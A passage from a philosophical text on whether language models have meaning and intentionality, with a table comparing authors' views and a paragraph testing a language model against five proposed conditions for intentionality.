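| Rosenberg and Veit | Meaningless, like everyone's | Without content, like everyone's |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Meaningless, though readers pretend otherwise | Not about what the words are about |
| Grindrod | Meaningful, because the model uses an existing language | Probably not about the world |
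| *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* | Derivative | At most derivative |
| Choi | Meaningful wherever someone can specify what is correct | Intentional in the same sense as a brain's |

If having intentionality means meeting certain conditions, whether a language model has it also depends on how those conditions combine. Five conditions were used earlier to compare a thermostat, a chess program, a bird and a person. A language model responds fairly reliably to facts, uses its own states and draws inferences. Whether it can be wrong by its own standard is disputed, and there is little sign that it has a stake in being right. So it meets three or four of the five. It has no intentionality if all five are necessary, and has it outright if any three are enough. If the conditions are weighted equally, it scores 60 or 80 per cent, and if the threshold is vague, there may be no fact about whether it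 has intentionality.
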